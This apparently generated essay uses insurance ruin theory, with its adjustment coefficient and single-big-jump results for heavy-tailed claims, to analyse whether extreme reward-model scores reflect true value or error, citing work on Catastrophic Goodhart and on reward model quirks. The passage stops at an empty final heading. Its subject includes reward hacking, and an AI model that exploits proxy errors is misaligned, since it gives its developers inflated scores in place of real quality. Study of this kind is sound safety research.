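# What insurance ruin theory says about extreme proxy scores: true value or error?

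## What do an insurer's ruin and a high proxy score have in common?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a single score, which should be higher when people would like the answer more. AI developers use these scores to choose among a model's answers, or to train the model towards answers that score better. If one answer out of many thousands gets the highest score anyone has seen, the answer may be excellent or the score may be wrong, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Ruin theory, the branch of actuarial mathematics that studies how insurance companies go bankrupt, has dealt with a similar question since 1903, namely whether an insurer's losses exceeded its money because of a long run of bad claims or one enormous claim.

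In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten public reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, at least 128,000 tokens including words, fragments of words, bits of code and emoji. The smallest model gave its highest score, 4.562, to "LOVE". It gave 4.219 to "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The model's average score was about −5.3, so both words sit roughly seven standard deviations above it. "Sonder" is a stranger answer than "LOVE", and it was also one of the few words that scored highly both as the best thing ever and as the worst thing ever. It can hardly be both, so some of its score presumably comes from something other than being a good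 answer.

### Splitting the score

Write U for the proxy score, the number that somebody optimises, and V for the true value, what that person really wants. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

Any score can be split this way, because X is whatever remains after subtracting V. The conclusions depend on what we assume about V and X, above all how often each takes extreme values.

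V has to be on the same scale as U for the subtraction to make sense, but a reward model's scale has no fixed zero. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons in which a person looks at two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. The standard statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer A to B at 1/(1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))). This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. A score of 4.562 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility for this reason. The decomposition still works, because a constant shift can be included in X, where it affects all answers equally.

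V and X are fixed numbers for any given answer. They become random when the answer is drawn at random, and their values then depend on the distribution it is drawn from. The base distribution, also called the base policy or reference policy, is the distribution of outcomes before any optimisation. For a language model, these outcomes are its outputs before reward training or selection. The prior mean is the average of V under the base distribution. Picking an answer blindly gives the prior mean on average, so optimisation is useful only if it does better than that.

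Even modest optimisation shifts selection into the tail of the base distribution. One common method, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top one per cent of scores about half the time. A reward model can be right about nearly every ordinary answer and still mislead in this top range. Gui and colleagues criticise the usual benchmarks for averaging over just those answers that are rarely selected.

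### The insurer's side

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced the classical model of an insurer in 1903, and Harald Cramér took it up again in the 1930s. The insurer starts with capital u, collects premiums at a steady rate c, and pays claims Y₁, Y₂, … as they arrive at random times. If N(t) claims have arrived by time t, the surplus is

R(t) = u + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)).

Ruin happens if the surplus ever falls below zero. *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes* (Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller, 2004) starts from a model in which claims arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, and their sizes are independent and have the same distribution with mean μ. The premium rate c is larger than the expected claims per unit of time, λμ. This margin makes the surplus drift upwards, so ruin is possible but not certain, as it eventually would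 be without the margin.

Suppose an insurer expects one claim a month, averaging €1 million, and charges €1.2 million a month in premiums. It has €20 million in the bank. A few years of slightly more frequent and slightly larger claims than expected could use that up, and so could a single €30 million warehouse fire in an otherwise quiet month.

Ruin can be written in a form closer to the proxy score. Premiums only add to the surplus, so it can fall below zero only when a claim arrives. If Tᵢ is the waiting time before claim i, that claim costs the insurer Yᵢ − cTᵢ, net of the premiums earned during the wait. Ruin means that, for some n, the first n of these net losses add up to more than u. For a well-capitalised insurer u is large, so ruin means that one of these sums is extreme.

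A high proxy score is a high value of V + X, the true value plus the error. With both ruin and a high proxy score, a sum has passed a high level and we want to know which term took it there. Klüppelberg and colleagues say it is of prime interest to understand how ruin happens, as well as how likely it is. How it happens differs in kind between insurers that have an adjustment coefficient (the exponential rate at which ruin becomes unlikely as capital grows) and insurers whose claims follow the rule of the single big jump. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens to the average of V among answers with V + X ≥ t as the threshold t rises.

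The two situations are almost the same, but they differ in ways that could stop a theorem from carrying over. An insurer's claims usually all come from one distribution, so no claim is more likely than another to have caused the ruin, and the only open question is whether one claim or many caused it. The true value V and the error X generally have different distributions. If only one of them made the score extreme, it matters a great deal whether it was V or X.

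An insurer wants to avoid ruin, so it needs to know how probable ruin is and how much more capital would make it rare enough. Someone who optimises a proxy, by contrast, produces the extreme score on purpose. Even if only one random answer in a million scores above t, an optimiser with enough computing power will still produce one, by drawing more answers or by training the model. The probability of ruin, the central quantity of the classical theory, is therefore less directly useful here than how ruin happens. Different ways of forcing a high score may also produce different kinds of high-scoring answer.

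When one huge term explains an extreme sum, the result is always bad for an insurer, because the term is a large claim. For a proxy score, the result is good if the term is the true value V, which the optimiser was trying to make large, and bad if it is the error X.

### Light tails, heavy tails and a confusing word

How a sum becomes extreme depends on how quickly large values of its terms become rare. The tail function F̄(t), which is the probability that a random quantity exceeds t, describes this. A quantity is light-tailed if F̄(t) falls at least as fast as some exponential, meaning that F̄(t) stays below C·exp(−θt) for some positive constants C and θ. It is heavy-tailed if F̄(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(θt)·F̄(t) grows without limit for every positive θ.

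| Distribution | F̄(t) | F̄(10) | F̄(20) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | roughly exp(−t²/2)/(2.5t) for large t | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | light |
| Exponential, mean 1 | exp(−t) | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | light |
| Lognormal (exponential of a standard normal) | chance that a standard normal exceeds ln t | 0.011 | 0.0014 | heavy |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | t⁻² for t ≥ 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | heavy |

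Once a Pareto quantity has passed 10, it has a one in four chance of also passing 20. The chance is about one in eight for a lognormal quantity and one in 22,000 for an exponential one. The tail index in the last row of the table is the exponent α when F̄(t) falls like t^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The exponential distribution is a natural border between distributions in which a large sum tends to come from several moderately large values and those in which it tends to come from one very large value. Suppose two independent quantities with the same distribution have to add up to 20. Both can reach 10, with probability F̄(10)², or one can reach 20 alone, with probability F̄(20). For the exponential, the two probabilities are equal. For the normal, two values of 10 are more likely by a factor of about 10⁴², while for the Pareto, a single value of 20 is more likely by a factor of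 25. This comparison is crude, because the sum can reach 20 in other ways, but it illustrates the two ways an insurer can be ruined, by a run of bad claims or by a single warehouse fire.

Mathematicians make the second story precise with a narrower class. A distribution on the positive numbers is subexponential if the sum of two independent copies exceeds a large t about twice as often as one copy does:

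P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X₁ > t) → 2 as t → ∞.

*Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2008) traces the condition to Chistyakov and explains why the number is two. The larger of two copies exceeds t about twice as often as one copy does. If the sum exceeds t no more often than the larger copy does, then the sum essentially never exceeds t unless one of the terms does so by itself.

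The exponential distribution fails this test badly. Its ratio is exactly 1 + t, so the sum of two copies exceeds 10 eleven times as often as a single copy does. In nine out of every eleven cases where the sum exceeds 10, neither term exceeds 10 alone.

Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed. The converse is false, since a heavy tail can fall in ever larger steps, but Foss and colleagues remark that practically all the heavy-tailed distributions used in applications are subexponential. The lognormal is, and so are distributions with power-law tails such as the Pareto. *Free subexponentiality* (2010) gives both as standard examples and connects the popularity of the class in insurance modelling to this one-large-term behaviour. The definition also extends to quantities that can be negative, such as errors.

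Here "subexponential" always has its heavy-tailed meaning, but in much of machine learning and high-dimensional statistics it means nearly the opposite. There, a variable is sub-exponential when its tail is no heavier than some exponential, which makes it light-tailed. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the word this way, for tails somewhat fatter than the normal distribution's. Kwa and colleagues, writing on reward optimisation in the same year, use it in the heavy-tailed sense. Mroueh's definition includes normal errors but not Pareto errors, and theirs does the reverse. The hyphen doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended.

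A language model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many answers, so their scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a score or an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. The maximum may also be very high, since, as Mroueh notes, most reward models end in a linear layer that doesn't limit the output.

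### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law has exceptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that its force depends critically on the tail of X, the discrepancy between goal and measure.

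It also covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, of which two need nothing more than selection for a high score. (The others involve causal interventions and agents who game the measure.)

In the regressional form, selection picks up noise along with value. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is a normally distributed error. If V and X are independent standard normals, answers that score 6 have an average true value of 3, and the other 3 is error. An average of 3 is still far above the prior mean of 0, and it rises with the score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless when the error is normal, but the table above gives some reason to doubt that it would be with a Pareto error.

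In the extremal form, by contrast, the proxy's relation to value changes in regions that nobody looked at when choosing the proxy. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. The gauge is wrong in the same direction every time, so the error isn't noise. The relation may change because the process being measured changes at the extremes, or because the proxy was always a simplification that left out terms too small to notice in ordinary cases but large in extreme ones. A reward model that learned from comparisons between ordinary answers could easily go wrong like this on a very strange one, and "sonder" may be a small instance.

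U = V + X holds in both forms. In the simple regressional model, the error X has the same distribution whatever the true value V is, but in the extremal form X depends on the kind of answer, and so usually on V as well. The best-known theorems about extreme sums assume independent terms, which suits the regressional model much better than the extremal form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is one of the attempts to do without that assumption for proxies.

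## How do many ordinary claims ruin an insurer?

Suppose the same insurer, which expects one claim a month averaging €1 million and collects €1.2 million a month in premiums, has €60 million in the bank. If its claims have an exponential distribution, it will probably never go bankrupt. If it does, the most likely reason is that for about twenty years claims were about 20 per cent more frequent than expected and about 20 per cent larger on average, though no single claim looked alarming.

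In *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, Englund and Martin-Löf date Lundberg's study of ruin probabilities to 1926. Few people could follow Lundberg's notation, but Cramér could, and from 1930 he developed the work into a coherent theory.

### The model and its margin

The surplus is still R(t) = u + ct − (Y₁ + … + Y_N(t)), where claims arrive at an average rate λ and have mean size μ. The classical theory assumes that claims arrive as a Poisson process, so the waits between them are independent and exponential with mean 1/λ. Claim sizes don't depend on the waits.

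The safety loading η is the insurer's margin as a fraction of its expected claims, (c − λμ)/(λμ), which is 0.2 here. Lemvig (2023), in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance*, notes that ruin is certain even when premiums equal expected claims, because the surplus then falls below zero infinitely often. Lemvig also lists what the model leaves out, including seasons, customers who leave, and shareholders who prefer dividends to an ever-growing surplus.

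### The adjustment coefficient

Let L(t) be the insurer's net loss up to time t, which is total claims minus total premiums so far. Ruin happens if L(t) ever exceeds u, and ψ(u) is the probability of ruin. L(t) falls on average, by €0.2 million a month in the example.

The theory uses exp(θL(t)) for some positive θ, which gives extra weight to large losses. If θ is small, the average of exp(θL(t)) shrinks over time because L(t) tends to drift downward. If θ is large, the average grows because a few histories with large losses make up most of it. There is normally one value of θ in between at which the average stays at 1.

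To find this value, write M(θ) for the average of exp(θY) over claim sizes Y, the moment generating function of a claim. Then

E[exp(θL(t))] = exp(t·[λ(M(θ) − 1) − cθ]).

The expression in square brackets is zero at θ = 0 and at first decreases, because c is larger than λμ. It is also convex, so if M(θ) grows large enough while still finite, the expression turns upwards and crosses zero once more. The crossing point is the adjustment coefficient R, the positive solution of

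λ(M(R) − 1) = cR.

R, written without a t, is a different quantity from the surplus R(t). In *Notes on risk theory*, Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011) draw R as the point where the curve λ(M(θ) − 1) meets the line cθ. A higher premium makes the line steeper and moves the meeting point to the right, so R increases.

For exponential claims with mean 1, M(θ) = 1/(1 − θ) for θ below 1. With λ = 1 and c = 1.2, the equation becomes R/(1 − R) = 1.2R, so R = 1/6. Most other distributions need a numerical solution, but Martin-Löf and Sköllermo give an approximation for small loadings, R ≈ 2ημ/E[Y²]. It is a little rough for a loading of 20 per cent, where it gives 0.2 instead of 0.167. Doubling a small loading therefore roughly doubles R, and claims that vary more around the same mean reduce it.

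### Lundberg's bound and Cramér's limit

Future claims don't depend on past ones, so exp(R·L(t)) is a martingale, which means that its expected future value, given everything so far, is its present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is also a martingale. No rule for when to stop playing can change the gambler's expected wealth, provided there is a deadline. Lemvig derives Lundberg's bound by applying this fact to an insurer who stops at ruin.

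At the start L is 0, so exp(R·L) is 1. Stop the clock at ruin or at a deadline t, whichever comes first. The expected value of exp(R·L) at that moment is still 1. If ruin came first, L is above u and exp(R·L) is above exp(Ru). If the deadline came first, exp(R·L) is at least positive. Therefore

1 ≥ exp(Ru) · P(ruin by time t),

and moving the deadline to infinity gives Lundberg's bound,

ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru).

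The argument ignores the histories that survive to the deadline, which costs nothing in the end because L drifts towards minus infinity in them. It also ignores the overshoot, the amount by which the last claim carries L past u, and this costs a constant factor. With exponential claims the factor is easy to find. The exponential distribution has no memory, so however much of the last claim it took to reach u, the part beyond u is again exponential with mean 1. The average of exp(R × overshoot) is then M(1/6) = 1.2, and

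ψ(u) = exp(−u/6)/1.2 = 0.833·exp(−u/6)

exactly, for every u. For other claim distributions the overshoot settles into a stable pattern only as u grows, so the corresponding result is a limit. Cramér's version is that exp(Ru)·ψ(u) tends to a constant

C = (c − λμ)/(λM′(R) − c),

where M′ is the derivative of M. In the example, C is 0.2/0.24, which is 0.833 again.

With €20 million, the insurer has a 3 per cent chance of eventual ruin. With €60 million, the chance is about one in 26,000. Every further €14 million divides the chance by ten.

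### Exponential tilting

Tilting a distribution by θ means multiplying the probability of each outcome y by exp(θy), then dividing by M(θ) so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Actuaries call this the Esscher transform, after the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo explain that the normal approximation to a total of many claims is good near the average total but poor far above it. Esscher's method tilts the distribution until the high total being studied becomes the average, applies the normal approximation there, and converts the result back to the original distribution. Cramér used the same device in his 1938 paper *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, whose English translator thinks that Cramér's insurance work inspired the problem.

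Tilting exponential claims with mean 1 by R = 1/6 produces exponential claims with mean 1.2. Claims near zero become one-sixth less likely, claims around €1 million stay about as likely as before, and claims around €6 million become 2.3 times as likely.

Exponential weights have a property that no other weights have. Since exp(θ(y₁ + y₂)) = exp(θy₁)·exp(θy₂), tilting a sum of independent terms amounts to tilting each term separately by the same θ, and the terms remain independent. The extra size is spread over all of them. The terms don't need to have the same distribution either. If the true value V and the error X are independent standard normals, a tilt of 3 moves the average of each from 0 to 3, which is how a score of 6 came to be half value and half error in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model. (Tilted distributions also arise when an optimiser maximises a score and pays a penalty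 for KL divergence, a measure of how far it has moved from the base distribution.)

After the whole loss process is tilted by R, claims are still independent and still arrive as a Poisson process, but their sizes follow the tilted distribution and their rate becomes λM(R). Premiums stay the same.

| Per month, € million except the first row | Ordinary | Tilted by R = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 1 | 1.2 |
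| Average claim | 1 | 1.2 |
| Total claims | 1 | 1.44 |
| Premiums | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Change in surplus | +0.2 | −0.24 |

The last row contains the two numbers in Cramér's constant, the ordinary monthly gain divided by the tilted monthly loss.

### What ruined insurers have in common

The tilted column describes what happens to insurers that go bankrupt. If the first claim costs an insurer x, net of the premiums it earned while waiting, it has capital u − x left. Its chance of ruin is then about C·exp(−R(u − x)), which is exp(Rx) times what it was before. By Bayes' rule, a first net loss of x is therefore exp(Rx) times as common among insurers that end in ruin as among all insurers. This weighting is a tilt by R. The net loss is the claim minus c times the wait, so the tilt makes large claims and short waits more common. It raises the claim rate from λ to λ + cR, which in the example is 1 +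 1.2/6 = 1.2, as in the table.

The claims still come from the ordinary distribution, and the tilt appears only because we look back at the insurers that failed. *Local tail asymptotics for the joint distribution of length and of maximum* (2019) describes the same effect for random walks that drift downwards. A walk that reaches a very high level climbs to it at the tilted rate, then comes down at its ordinary rate. Similarly, an insurer that could keep trading while in debt would recover after ruin by an average of €0.2 million a month.

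The Bayes argument covers the first few claims, but ruin may take hundreds. In *Conditioned Limit Theorems Relating a Random Walk to its Associate* (1982), Asmussen proved a theorem about all the claims and waits up to ruin. Given that ruin happens, the fraction of claims below each size and the fraction of waits below each length are within any chosen margin of their values under the tilted distribution, with probability tending to 1 as u grows. The theorem holds without Poisson arrivals, provided the waits are independent and have a common distribution.

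Under the tilted averages, the insurer earns €1 million between claims and pays €1.2 million per claim, so it loses €0.2 million each time and €60 million after about 300 claims. At €0.24 million a month, this takes about 250 months. *Approximations for the Probability of Ruin Within Finite Time* (Asmussen, 1982) also gives the exact mean and variance of the time to ruin for exponential claims. Here the mean is 255 months and the standard deviation is 124, so a decline of 11 or 32 years would not be unusual.

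Over 250 months the insurer pays out about €360 million and takes in €300 million. The largest of its 300 claims is about €7.5 million on average, compared with €6.3 million for the largest of 300 ordinary claims. An auditor who looked only at the biggest claims would have trouble telling this insurer from a healthy one. The claim that causes ruin tends to be larger than most, because a large claim is more likely to use up the remaining capital, but at about €3.2 million on average it is only about a twentieth of the capital lost.

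Asmussen also showed that the surplus falls along a nearly straight line from u to zero, with deviations that grow only like the square root of u. The path looks nearly straight only if the insurer starts with a lot of capital. If it starts with €60 million, the surplus halfway through the decline is €30 million give or take €15 million, and a graph would look quite ragged. If it starts with €6 billion, the surplus at that point is €3 billion give or take €150 million. *Sample path behavior of a Lévy insurance risk process approaching ruin* (2013) attributes this kind of ruin to a "build up of small claims" that makes the losses behave as though they had an upward drift.

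Asmussen expected people working in insurance to regard most of these results as curiosities, because Cramér had already supplied the probability of ruin, ψ(u). For proxy scores, these results are more useful than ψ(u).

### Why the decline is slow, but not too slow

The insurer could also lose its money faster, through a few terrible years, or more slowly. We can compare these paths using a bound from Martin-Löf and Sköllermo. For exponential claims with λ = 1, the probability that claims average at least x a month over t months is at most exp(−t(√x − 1)²), for any x above 1. If claims average x a month, losing €60 million takes 60/(x − 1.2) months.

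| Claims per month (€ million) | Months to lose €60 million | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 600 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.44 | 250 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 75 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 21 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An insurer can be ruined by slightly bad luck over fifty years or very bad luck over a short time. The tilted pace of 1.44, between these extremes, is the most likely way to reach ruin, and its bound, exp(−10), equals Lundberg's bound for u = 60. A single claim of more than €60 million has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so it adds almost nothing to the risk.

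### Where heavy tails stop the argument

Everything so far depends on M(θ) being finite for some positive θ. With heavy-tailed claims, such as Pareto or lognormal, exp(θy) grows faster than the tail shrinks for every positive θ, so M(θ) is infinite. The equation for R then has no positive solution, because its left side is infinite for every positive R. The average of exp(θL(t)) is also infinite for every t > 0, so there is no martingale to stop at ruin. Tilting fails too, because it would require dividing by infinity. Asmussen therefore excludes lognormal and Pareto claims at the outset.

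For such claims, the exponential bound itself is false. If the first claim arrives within a month and exceeds u + c, it ruins the insurer by itself. This has probability (1 − exp(−λ))·F̄(u + c), so ψ(u) is at least that large. When F̄ falls more slowly than every exponential, ψ(u) must too, so no bound of the form exp(−Ru) can hold for all u. With subexponential claims, ψ(u) typically falls only as fast as the area under the claims' tail beyond u, a standard result that *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) presents alongside Cramér's.

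Light-tailed claims don't always have an adjustment coefficient R. Suppose F̄(y) = exp(−y)/(1 + y)². Then M(θ) rises to 2 at θ = 1 and is infinite beyond that. If one such claim arrives per month on average and the monthly premium is more than 1, the curve λ(M(θ) − 1) stops before it meets the line cθ again, so R doesn't exist. This case is unusual because the insurer would be charging more than about two and a half times its expected claims. *Sample path behavior of a Lévy insurance risk process approaching ruin* treats the class it belongs to separately, because ruin in that class involves one large jump in the losses even though the claims are light-tailed.

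One claim can also ruin an insurer when M is finite. If an insurer with Pareto claims caps every payout at €100 million, M(θ) is finite for all θ and, with premiums above expected claims, R exists. All the theorems above then hold, but their limits describe insurers with far more than €100 million in capital, and a single claim can still ruin an insurer with €60 million.

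## When does a single claim cause ruin?

An insurer with heavy-tailed claims has no adjustment coefficient, so Lundberg's argument can't be used to find its chance of ruin. The alternative argument starts with the sum of two claims and extends to the total of all claims the insurer will ever pay.

### One large term among several

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be independent claims with the same subexponential distribution, and let F̄(t) = P(Y₁ > t). By definition, P(Y₁ + Y₂ > t) is about 2F̄(t) when t is large. The Pareto distribution with tail index 2, where F̄(t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1, is a convenient example.

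Suppose one claim has an ordinary value, say 3. The total then exceeds t only if the other claim exceeds t − 3. For large t this is hardly more likely than exceeding t, since a Pareto claim that exceeds 997 also exceeds 1,000 with probability 99.4 per cent. The same holds for any other ordinary value, because all subexponential distributions are long-tailed, meaning that F̄(t + c)/F̄(t) tends to 1 for every fixed c. Either claim can be the large one, so the probability that the total exceeds t is about 2F̄(t) for large t.

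The sum can also exceed t because both claims are large, but at t = 1,000 the probability that both exceed 500 is only eight millionths of 2F̄(t).

The factor of two is a limit that the ratio approaches from above as the threshold rises. An exact calculation for this Pareto distribution shows that the sum of two claims exceeds 20 about 2.48 times as often as one claim does. The ratio falls to 2.09 at a threshold of 100 and 2.01 at 1,000.

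The same reasoning works for any fixed number n of claims, and the sum exceeds a large t with probability about nF̄(t). Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, get this from the largest claim alone. The largest of n claims exceeds t with probability 1 − (1 − F̄(t))ⁿ, which is close to nF̄(t) when F̄(t) is small. The rule holds even for Pareto claims with a tail index above 2, to which the central limit theorem also applies. The two results don't conflict, because the central limit theorem describes ordinary fluctuations of the sum around its average and the single big jump describes its far tail. (If n grows along with t, it's no longer obvious which of them applies.)

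We can also say how large the other terms are. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (Beck, Blath and Scheutzow, 2013) defines a class of distributions by the single big jump, and *On the structure of a class of distributions* (Xu, Scheutzow and colleagues, 2014) states the definition in two equivalent forms. Given that the sum exceeds t, the largest term almost certainly exceeds t − K, for some large K that doesn't depend on t. Equivalently, the second-largest term almost certainly stays below some fixed K, however large t becomes.

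### Terms with different tails

A lemma in *The principle of a single big jump* (Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, 2005) covers terms with different distributions, such as the true value V and the error X in a proxy score. If V and X are independent, then under a condition on their tails

P(V + X ≥ t) ≈ F̄_V(t) + F̄_X(t)

for large t, in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The reasoning is the same as before. Either V is large and X is ordinary, which has probability about F̄_V(t), or the reverse, which has probability about F̄_X(t). The chance that X is the large term, given an extreme score, is therefore its share of the total:

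F̄_X(t) / (F̄_V(t) + F̄_X(t)).

If large errors are three times as common as equally large true values, three in four extreme scores come from the error.

The condition is that, for some subexponential distribution F, the ratios F̄_V(t)/F̄(t) and F̄_X(t)/F̄(t) must both converge to constants as t grows, and at least one constant must be positive. The other may be zero, in which case its term has a much lighter tail and its share shrinks to zero. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Processes with Non-Stationary Arrivals and Subexponential Claims* (2013) uses this case in one of its proofs. V and X may take negative values, because only their upper tails matter.

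At least one of the tails must be subexponential. If V and X are independent standard normals, the probability that V + X exceeds 6 is more than 5,000 times F̄_V(6) + F̄_X(6). Nearly all of those scores come from two moderately large terms, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

### From single claims to ruin

Ruin involves a sum with no fixed number of terms, since the insurer may receive any number of claims before it fails. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula handles this by using the number of records, meaning new highs in the insurer's cumulative net loss, instead of the number of claims.

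The net loss L(t) starts at zero and drifts downwards, but occasionally a claim lifts it above its previous maximum, setting a new record. Ruin means that the highest record is above u. Future claims don't depend on past ones, so the process starts afresh after each record, and the chance q of setting another is always the same. The number of records therefore has a geometric distribution, with probability (1 − q)qⁿ of exactly n records.

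To find q, we need to know where L is when a claim arrives. With Poisson arrivals and steady premiums, L spends on average the same time at every depth d below the old record before it sets a new one, namely 1/c per unit of depth. From depth d, a claim beats the record by more than x if it is larger than d + x. Adding up over all depths gives a probability of

(λ/c) × (area under F̄ beyond x).

The whole area under F̄ is the mean claim μ, so q = λμ/c. In terms of the safety loading η, this is 1/(1 + η). The amount by which a new record beats the old one exceeds x with probability

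F̄_I(x) = (1/μ) × (area under F̄ beyond x),

which actuaries call the integrated tail. If Z₁, Z₂, … are independent amounts with this tail, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula is

ψ(u) = Σ (1 − q)qⁿ · P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ > u),

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is exact for every u, with light or heavy tails. For exponential claims with mean 1 the amounts Z are again exponential with mean 1, and the formula reproduces the 0.833·exp(−u/6) found earlier.

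Now suppose F_I is subexponential. Each probability in the sum is then about nF̄_I(u), so

ψ(u) ≈ F̄_I(u) · Σ (1 − q)n·qⁿ = F̄_I(u) · q/(1 − q) = F̄_I(u)/η.

The factor 1/η is the average number of records, which is five when the loading η is 0.2. Each record has probability F̄_I(u) of exceeding the previous maximum by more than u, which is enough to cause ruin by itself.

The approximation nF̄_I(u) holds for each fixed n once u is large enough, but how large depends on n. Since the sum contains every n, the approximation alone doesn't establish the limit of the whole sum. Klüppelberg and colleagues solve this by quoting a bound due to Harry Kesten. For subexponential amounts and any small ε, P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ > u) is at most K(1 + ε)ⁿF̄_I(u) for some constant K and every u and n. If ε is small, the weights qⁿ shrink faster than (1 + ε)ⁿ grows, so cases with very many records don't change the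 limit.

Anthony Pakes proved a version of this limit for waiting times in queues in 1975, and Noël Veraverbeke proved one for random walks in 1977. Embrechts and Veraverbeke applied it to insurers in *Estimates for the probability of ruin* (1982).

### Why the integrated tail appears

The ruin probability ψ(u) depends on the area under the tail rather than on F̄(u), the chance that a claim exceeds the insurer's starting capital, because the claim that causes ruin can come at any time and the insurer's capital grows until then.

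Suppose the surplus rises along its average path until one claim wipes it out. After t months it is about u + (c − λμ)t, and claims arrive at rate λ, so the chance that a fatal claim arrives in the next short interval dt is λF̄(u + (c − λμ)t)dt. Adding this up over all future times gives

λ ∫ F̄(u + (c − λμ)t) dt = F̄_I(u)/η,

the same answer as before. Doubling a small loading makes the surplus grow twice as fast, so it passes through each range of values in half the time and the chance of ruin halves. With light-tailed claims, doubling a small loading roughly doubles the exponential rate R, which helps a well-capitalised insurer far more.

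Foss and colleagues give this argument as the intuition behind the theorem. Palmowski (2021), in *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment*, writes it out for an insurer whose conditions change over time, and Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, turns it into a short proof. For the lower bound, Zachary draws a line that falls slightly faster than the average loss. At any given time the loss is very probably above this line, and a claim larger than u plus the depth of the line then takes it past u. Summing these probabilities over all claims gives at least F̄_I(u)/η in the limit.

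Proving the upper bound requires ruling out other routes to ruin. Zachary draws a second line that starts well above zero and falls slightly more slowly than the process does on average, so the process rarely climbs above it. If the line starts high enough, the only route to a very high level that matters is a jump past that level the first time the process crosses the line. Routes that need a second unusual climb add a negligible amount to the probability of ruin.

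The lower bound requires only that F_I is long-tailed, while the upper bound requires that it is subexponential. The second requirement can't be relaxed, because Dmitry Korshunov proved in 1997 that the formula holds only if F_I is subexponential. The claim distribution can be subexponential even when F_I isn't. *On a transformation between distributions* (Xu, Scheutzow and Wang, 2014) discusses an example, but it is artificial, with a tail that falls at abruptly changing rates. For the usual Pareto and lognormal claims, both the claim distribution and F_I are subexponential.

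### The same insurer with Pareto claims

Take the insurer from before, with one claim a month averaging €1 million and a loading of 0.2, but let the claims have the tail F̄(x) = (1 + x/2)⁻³. This is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Its mean is 1 and its tail index is 3. The area under the tail beyond u is (1 + u/2)⁻², so

ψ(u) ≈ 5/(1 + u/2)².

At u = 60 this is 5/961, or about 0.005, which is more than a hundred times the value for exponential claims with the same mean and loading.

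The power has dropped from 3 for the claims to 2 for the ruin probability. For Pareto-type claims, the ruin probability has a tail index one lower than the claims do, because an insurer with more capital is exposed to a ruinous claim for longer. Extra capital therefore reduces the risk of ruin much less than it does with exponential claims. With exponential claims, another €14 million always makes ruin ten times less likely. With these Pareto claims, the insurer eventually has to multiply its capital by about 3.2 to get the same improvement.

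The formula is a limit for large capital, as Konstantinidis (1999) notes in *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, which sets it beside three other methods for Pareto claims. At €60 million it is only indicative. The Pollaczek–Khinchine sum is exact, and a numerical evaluation of it shows how far off the limit is:

| Capital (€ million) | Exponential claims | Pareto claims, limit formula | Pareto claims, numerical |
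|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 600 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000055 | 0.000059 |

At €60 million the true probability is about three times what the formula gives. The formula assumes that one record supplies the whole amount, but when one record is very large there are on average ten others, and each adds about €2 million. The large record then needs to contribute only about €40 million, which is considerably more likely than €60 million. At €600 million the other records hardly matter, and the formula is about 7 per cent too low.

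For an insurer with €60 million, a single large claim is already the main danger, but a stretch of somewhat bad luck can first leave it with too little money to survive one. The rule of one big jump, taken literally, applies to an insurer with a good deal more money.

### What happens before the fatal claim

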